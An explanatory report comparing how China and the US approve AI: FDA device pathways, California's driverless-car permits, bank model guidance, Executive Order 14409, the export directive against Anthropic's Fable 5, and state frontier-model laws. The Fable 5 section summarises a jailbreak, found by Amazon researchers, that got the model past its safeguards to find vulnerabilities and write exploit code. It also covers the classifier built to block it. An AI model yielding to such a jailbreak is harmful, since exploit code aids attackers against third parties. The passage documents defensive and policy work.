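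Trivium China's count is weaker evidence that approval places little burden on companies, because about 86% of the tools in it came from the deep synthesis registry, where companies can file after launch. Only 505 came from the newer registry for generative AI services, where officials review a product before launch. The counts are also a poor measure of the technology's quality. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, while DeepSeek had three.

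Dozens of cities also offer companies 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, according to Qian, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some of the growth may therefore come from the subsidies. The registry also doesn't show how many products companies would have launched without the rules.

The review of a newly developed model usually takes two to five months, a long time in a field where leading companies release several models a year. The delay probably hurts newcomers most. A start-up may have to wait before it earns anything from the public, while an established company whose first model has been through review can release new versions without a visible new filing. This gap in the checks on later versions may be one reason the rules have not slowed China's leading developers more.

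In practice, new public chatbots need approval through model filing, but the review mostly covers content and data. A filing number shows that a service gave acceptable answers when officials tested it. It provides very little evidence about whether the model could carry out a cyberattack, and the company may have received it for an older version. The CAC could settle part of the argument about how much filing burdens companies by publishing how many applied, when they applied, and how many never received a number.

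## Which US regulators already approve AI in particular uses?

China's officials review a chatbot because the public can use it, whereas in the United States the need for approval usually depends on the purpose for which a company sells a product. No federal statute requires approval for a general-purpose model as such. The invented company could therefore train its model, open its public chatbot and sell API access without applying to any sector regulator. Its hospital triage tool, however, counts as a medical device and needs FDA authorisation before sale.

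Using AI for a regulated purpose does not always require a regulator's approval. The FDA must authorize most medical devices before they are sold. Banks, however, check their own models, and federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, though California requires permits for driverless cars.

### How the FDA authorises an AI medical device

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intended use largely by the product's labels, advertising and functions. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a guide for digital health companies, warns that even low-risk software can fall under FDA regulation if its marketing refers to a disease or suggests time-critical use. So two companies could sell the same model, and only one might need authorisation.

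Makers of the lowest-risk devices mostly don't have to submit anything. AI products on the FDA's list came to the market by three routes:

| Route | Which products | What the maker has to show | AI devices listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally sold | The same intended use, and no technical differences that raise different questions of safety or effectiveness | 1,553 (96.2%) |
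| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective under the controls the FDA sets | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | The device's own evidence of safety and effectiveness, typically clinical | 21 (1.3%) |

These counts, from IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, cover the 1,614 devices listed in September 2026. The true number is probably higher, because FDA finds these devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and can miss some, according to the page that hosts its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

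The first route is a form of approval, despite its misleading official name, "premarket notification". The maker has to wait to sell its product until the FDA agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to the older device, called the predicate. For example, a company with software that flags bleeding on brain scans would name a similar tool that the FDA had already cleared. It might then run its software on several hundred stored scans to show that it finds bleeds about as reliably.

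The FDA usually decides on a 510(k) within 90 days, but it counts only its own review days. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). For De Novo requests, the agency's goal is 150 review days. A device that succeeds by that route can serve as the predicate for later ones, which saves competitors much of the work.

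Despite these waits, the list has grown rapidly, with 226 decisions from 2023 and 335 from 2025. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology, where hospitals have many old scans on which to test software.

### How much evidence supports a clearance

A 510(k) does not require a prospective study, in which researchers try the device on new patients and record what happens. Many makers instead rely on retrospective data, which existed before the study began. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by 2023. Only 368 had any reported study details, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Of the 305 devices with a reported method of data collection, 252 used only retrospective data.

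Evidence that a device improves patients' health is even rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for all 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness.

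The other devices may still be safe and tested. For software that only measures the size of a heart on a scan, a test of accuracy may be enough. The FDA's public summaries also leave out most of what a maker may submit, so hospitals can't use them to check that evidence.

Recalls give some idea of what the reviews miss. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for specialty, year and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical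 validation as for devices with it.

A later study makes that link look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from much the same list, so its results are not independent of the earlier ones. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, a typical device with no reported problems had an estimated 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

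Product type may explain much of the raw difference. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, and the fault in such a device may lie outside the AI. Together, the two studies suggest that more testing before clearance would prevent some recalls, but they don't show how many.

### Updating a model after clearance

A developer can retrain a model every few weeks, while a normal device review takes months. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan consists of the changes the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

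For example, the maker of the brain-scan software could plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. It might promise to release an update only if the software still found at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. Teaching the software to detect tumours would fall outside that plan and would need a new review.

The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count of 2025 clearances had a plan. The plans deal with updates, an issue that China's model filing largely leaves open. A plan works best if the maker can predict what will change, but the developer of a general-purpose model may discover only after training that a new version has gained an unplanned ability.

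### Software that escapes review

Congress removed some health software from the definition of a device in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, as DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) recounts. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
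- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can examine the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance on clinical decision support software and on wellness products. Under the more relaxed decision support guidance, the FDA will generally not enforce its requirements on software that offers a single recommendation if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also does not regulate low-risk wellness products, such as sleep or fitness trackers. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises that makers of these products must keep to general wellness and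 avoid claims about specific diseases.

The FDA's commissioner at the time said that the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made more than minor changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual. Such guidance does not bind companies or courts, but makers can use it to judge when the FDA is likely to act.

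Applied to products that might use the invented company's model, the rules would probably work as follows:

| Product | FDA review? |
|---|---|
| An app that suggests habits for better sleep | No, if it makes no claim about a disease |
| A tool that shows a doctor treatment options, with the guideline behind each | Probably not |
| A tool that tells patients which medicine to take | Yes |
| A tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
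| A general chatbot that a nurse happens to ask about chest pain | No, if the company does not sell it for medical use |

The last two rows show the limit of regulating by intended use. The nurse may get the same answer from the same model, with the same consequences for the patient, but only the triage tool needs FDA review.

### Driverless cars: self-certification and state permits

Under federal law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet national safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve car models before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. It also requires reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Its standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, and they do not include a driving test for software.

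California requires permits for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicles for public use. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service also deals with the state's utilities commission, which shares authority over driverless cars.

The DMV used these powers against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise vehicle. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the Cruise vehicle braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping again.

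Cruise met officials the next day. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It gave two main reasons in the order on testing: the cars might not be able to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's omission had made it harder for officials to judge the danger. Cruise could demand a hearing, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. The suspension had no end date, and to have it lifted, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported that Cruise could still test cars with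 a safety driver.

The permits did not prevent the accident, but they let the DMV stop every driverless Cruise car in California 22 days later, without a trial and before anyone had proved how widespread the fault was. They also gave the DMV a reason to punish incomplete information, since the agency could hardly judge the cars' safety without the company's records. This kind of control depends on being able to take the product out of use, which is not possible with open-weight models.

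California replaced its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For heavy trucks, which the state previously banned from driverless operation, each stage requires 500,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

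Driving 50,000 miles can reveal common faults, but not rare and serious ones. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, which is about 1,600 times as far. Much of the evidence about rare, serious faults therefore has to come from the safety case.

The DMV can now also limit a fleet's size, its speed, and where and in what weather it operates, which gives officials options short of suspending a company. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

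### Banks check their own models

Banks use models to set loan terms, detect fraud and estimate losses. The main federal document on checking these models was guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validation as generally happening before a bank first uses a model. People with enough expertise and independence examine the model's design, compare its output with real results and look for its limits. If a bank urgently needs a model, it can start using it before validation is complete, but with restrictions or closer monitoring. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier, even if the supplier keeps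 the code secret.

No regulator approves the model, and the guidance does not strictly require validation. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

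It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that used the invented company's API to help decide on loans would therefore have to work out its own checks, guided only by its general duty to manage risk. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) said the agencies still planned to ask for public comments on AI.

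### What frontier models lack

A defined use makes testing possible. If the triage tool's job is to find seriously ill patients, a hospital can run it on the records of 2,000 past patients, of whom perhaps 100 proved to be seriously ill. It can then count how many of those 100 the tool would have left waiting and compare that with the number the nurses left waiting. A general-purpose model has no such list of cases, because its users may ask it to write a poem, a contract or a computer virus.

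These sectors also have outcomes that people can measure, such as whether patients recover, cars crash or borrowers repay. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a hospital model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Those two numbers are enough to show that the model performed badly. A test of a frontier model's hacking skills measures only what the model can do, and the harm depends on who uses it, against whom, and how well the target defends itself.

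Knowing who is at risk also helps, because it shows whom a test has left out. Of the registered trials of AI heart devices, 42% excluded pregnant women, so a cardiologist knows to be careful with those patients. The people most at risk from a model that can break into computer networks may never have used it, so a sample of its users could miss them.

The FDA faces the same problem now that makers are starting to build medical products on general-purpose models. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found no authorised device that used generative AI by September 2026. This is hard to confirm because the FDA's list does not yet identify such devices. If the finding is right, the invented company's triage tool might have no suitable predicate and would probably need the De Novo route.

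In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The agency acknowledges that testing every possible input is impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take tests of clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and communication, and its maker would then have to confirm its performance on real patient data or in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA runs one of the oldest systems of approval before release, but it also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

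The paper does not commit the FDA to any action, and it leaves a practical problem unresolved. Many device makers build on another company's model and know little about its training data or design, so they may be unable to explain an error to the FDA. The agency reviews the finished device and deals with its maker. The developer of the underlying model can release a new version without applying to the FDA, as long as it does not sell the model for a medical purpose.

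## How did the US government come to review frontier models before release?

Until June 2026, a developer could release a general-purpose model in the United States without asking any federal authority. That month, three days after Anthropic launched two models, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off their foreign users, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of a model at the administration's request, although no statute required it to.

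### Reporting and voluntary testing

The federal government first placed a duty on frontier developers through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences.

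The order required companies to report to the government but not to wait for an answer. The invented company's model, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would have been over the threshold, but the company could have released it even if the test results were alarming. No publicly known model had used enough computation to reach the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

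Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The NIST unit that tests the models, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public information about the tests or include every frontier developer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that many of the other leading developers joined later. CAISI could test a model and share its findings with the developer, but it had no power to stop a release.

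In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House then drafted an executive order for a voluntary review of such models, lasting up to 90 days. In May, Trump chose not to sign it. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes a postponed ceremony and visible disagreement within the administration about how far to go. The order Trump signed on 2 June closely resembles a leaked text of the draft but shortens the maximum review from 90 days to 30.

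### What Executive Order 14409 says

Most of the new order deals with protecting government computers. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and it gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), describes this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA develop classified tests of how capable AI models are in cyber operations. They also determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
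2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is over the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

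In step 3, the order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which normally comes before the public release. The press often describes this step as a review before public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does. Suppose the invented company plans to give its model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Government testers could start work on 1 September, two months before the public gets access. The order does not set a length for the partner stage or explain what happens if a developer wants to skip it.

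Unlike the trigger in Biden's order, this one does not depend on training compute. It is also narrower, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason alone. The trigger is also less predictable. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not be able to work out in advance whether its model is covered.

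Section 3 sets no standard that a covered model must pass and no penalty for releasing one without a review. Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An essay in Just Security points out that the president would have needed a new or existing statute authorising such a requirement to create it lawfully, and the order does not invoke one.

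### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with US officials and others to test the safeguards in the preceding weeks. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

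At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, access to either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for all users that evening.

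Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 because of this jailbreak kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic was testing a claim made against its own product, and the government has not published an analysis to compare with Anthropic's.

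The official quoted by Axios also argued that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might happen within a few weeks. By this reasoning, a delay could be worthwhile even if this jailbreak was minor, because defenders would have time to prepare for whatever users found next.

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had addressed the risks. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for almost three weeks.

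Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to understand why the old ones justified a shutdown, but CAISI's own report is not public.

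The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work.

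### How a rule about foreigners removed a product from everyone

The directive did not bar Americans from using either model. To keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to know which users were American, but it says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An online account typically shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. They can't distinguish a Canadian engineer working in Texas from an American colleague. Citizenship is even harder to check when access is through an API, because a business passes on requests from its own customers, whom Anthropic may know nothing about. The directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately and a mistake could be a crime, so the only safe course was to switch the models off.

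Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to block the model for Americans too. The reported attempt to stop the launch and the form of the partial return support this view, although they don't prove it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the second letter exempted the trusted partners' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's own. By then the government was deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5, and employees' nationality no longer mattered at those it approved.

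### Why clause 3(c) did not prevent the shutdown

Clause 3(c) limits only what section 3 of the order authorises, although it looks like a broader promise that the government will not license AI models. Lutnick instead relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations, which existed long before the order.

Section 5 of the order protects those older powers by stating that nothing in the order impairs the authority the law gives to a department or its head. It also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so Anthropic could not have sued on the ground that the directive broke clause 3(c).

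A company that wanted to challenge the directive had to argue instead that export law did not allow it. Lawyers quickly found reasons to doubt that it did. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a second power covering items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities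 gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but sees no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the harder question of whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the weights or the code.

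BIS itself had taken a similar view of other software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. Access may therefore gradually give away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations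 do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export. If the possibility of slow reconstruction does not make sharing that software an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

A court may never rule on the directive. Anthropic did not sue over it, though the company was already fighting the administration in court over a separate decision to blacklist it as a supplier. One of its customers did sue: Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion filed the case on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claims that the directive exceeded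 the government's powers under the export statute and other laws. It also argues on free-speech grounds that the law protects the model's answers as informational materials.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, saw nothing to stop the government from imposing similar controls on another developer, such as OpenAI.

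### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, without waiting for a directive, limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at about 20 organisations and describes them as government-approved.

OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request. It argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to give everyone access that day.

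On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. The delay was 13 days, shorter than the 30 days the executive order allows for the government's review. That doesn't include whatever time officials had spent with the model before the announcement.

Anthropic lost a product that people were already using, and some of them had built their own software on it. OpenAI's public customers had to wait for a product they had never had. A developer that has seen both cases will probably prefer to negotiate before launch, even if it thinks it would win in court, because a lawsuit can take months. Legion complained that a company can't recover the ground it loses to competitors in the meantime.

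Anthropic has since promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff will work alongside the officials. The company also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said it had been ready by the deadline but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that also included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies.

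The executive order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework. The official explained that "just because things are unclassified" the White House did not have to broadcast them to everyone. What outsiders know therefore comes mostly from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke anonymously to the press. Axios' *Scoop* reports these details:

- The framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them.
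- A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees have only limited access, though it is unclear whether this means government staff, the developer's staff or both.
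- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The preference for nearly finished models makes the tests more relevant, because a developer can change a model a great deal in the last stages of training. It also makes delays more expensive, because the company may already have planned its launch and promised the model to customers.

The invented company could submit the closed model behind its chatbot and API for review if the NSA director designated the model. The framework would apparently not cover a release of the same model's weights. The exclusion may reflect the administration's support for open models or the difficulty of controlling them, but on safety grounds a weight release needs review more than access through a chatbot or API does, because the company could never recall the weights.

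People who disagree about much else object to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and argued that the country can't regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the document, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its testing and launch dates around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included which models it covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments.

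### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration added a public but much weaker document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

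Each company promises to monitor its models, both during training and in use, for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

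The Accord deals with a company's internal controls and does not require anyone to wait for the government before a release. But it covers risks beyond cyberattack and applies during training, before any outside partner has access. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a move toward self-policing, the opposite direction from the June order. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

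The signatories agreed to deadlines for their promises when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met to review compliance. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, but there is no stated penalty for missing one.

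### Is this licensing?

The administration calls the framework voluntary, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals. Clause 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service also says the June order stops short of formal licensing, and warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Some officials have described it differently. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was more explicit at a House hearing in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal"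 to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said the law did not require such a review.

The four questions from the start of the comparison show how much depends on which document one reads:

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) | Directive to Anthropic | White House Accord |
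|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | More than 10^26 FLOP | A classified cyber threshold | A letter to one company | The company's signature |
| Who decides? | The developer, which then reports | The NSA director, on whether a model is covered | The commerce secretary | The company, with an outside auditor |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Yes, for foreign users and in practice for everyone | No |
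| What is the sanction? | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | None stated | Criminal and civil penalties | None |

The argument for calling this de facto licensing is that developers have to consider the second and third columns together. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Conner at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this argument at length. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a power without public rules. A president could, for example, approve his own party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while its competitor launches. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

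Critics who favour free markets also fear political abuse, but they would rather the government not have the power at all. The James Madison Institute expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers an agreement, requiring no new law, under which developers give CAISI their most capable new models a few weeks before release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese competitors.

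Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI safety, says dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it calls this the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the launch and without agreed tests or thresholds. Anthropic took a similar position in the statement announcing the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

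The evidence supports the term "de facto licensing" only for a small group of companies. Fable 5 went on sale without the government's agreement, so no such system was working on 9 June. After the directive, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back until officials were satisfied, as a company would if it needed a licence. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but that alone does not show that Google would have waited for approval. Developers of open or less advanced models appear to be outside the framework.

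Even for the leading companies, the arrangement depends on a threat that no court has tested. If judges ruled that using a model over the internet is not an export, BIS would lose the tool Kessler described, unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or gave BIS another tool.

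## What do US state laws require before a model is released?

Unlike the federal arrangement, the state laws on frontier models are public and legally binding, but they give no official the power to hold back a release. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. The California and New York legislatures first passed stricter bills that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

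### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model (quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained.

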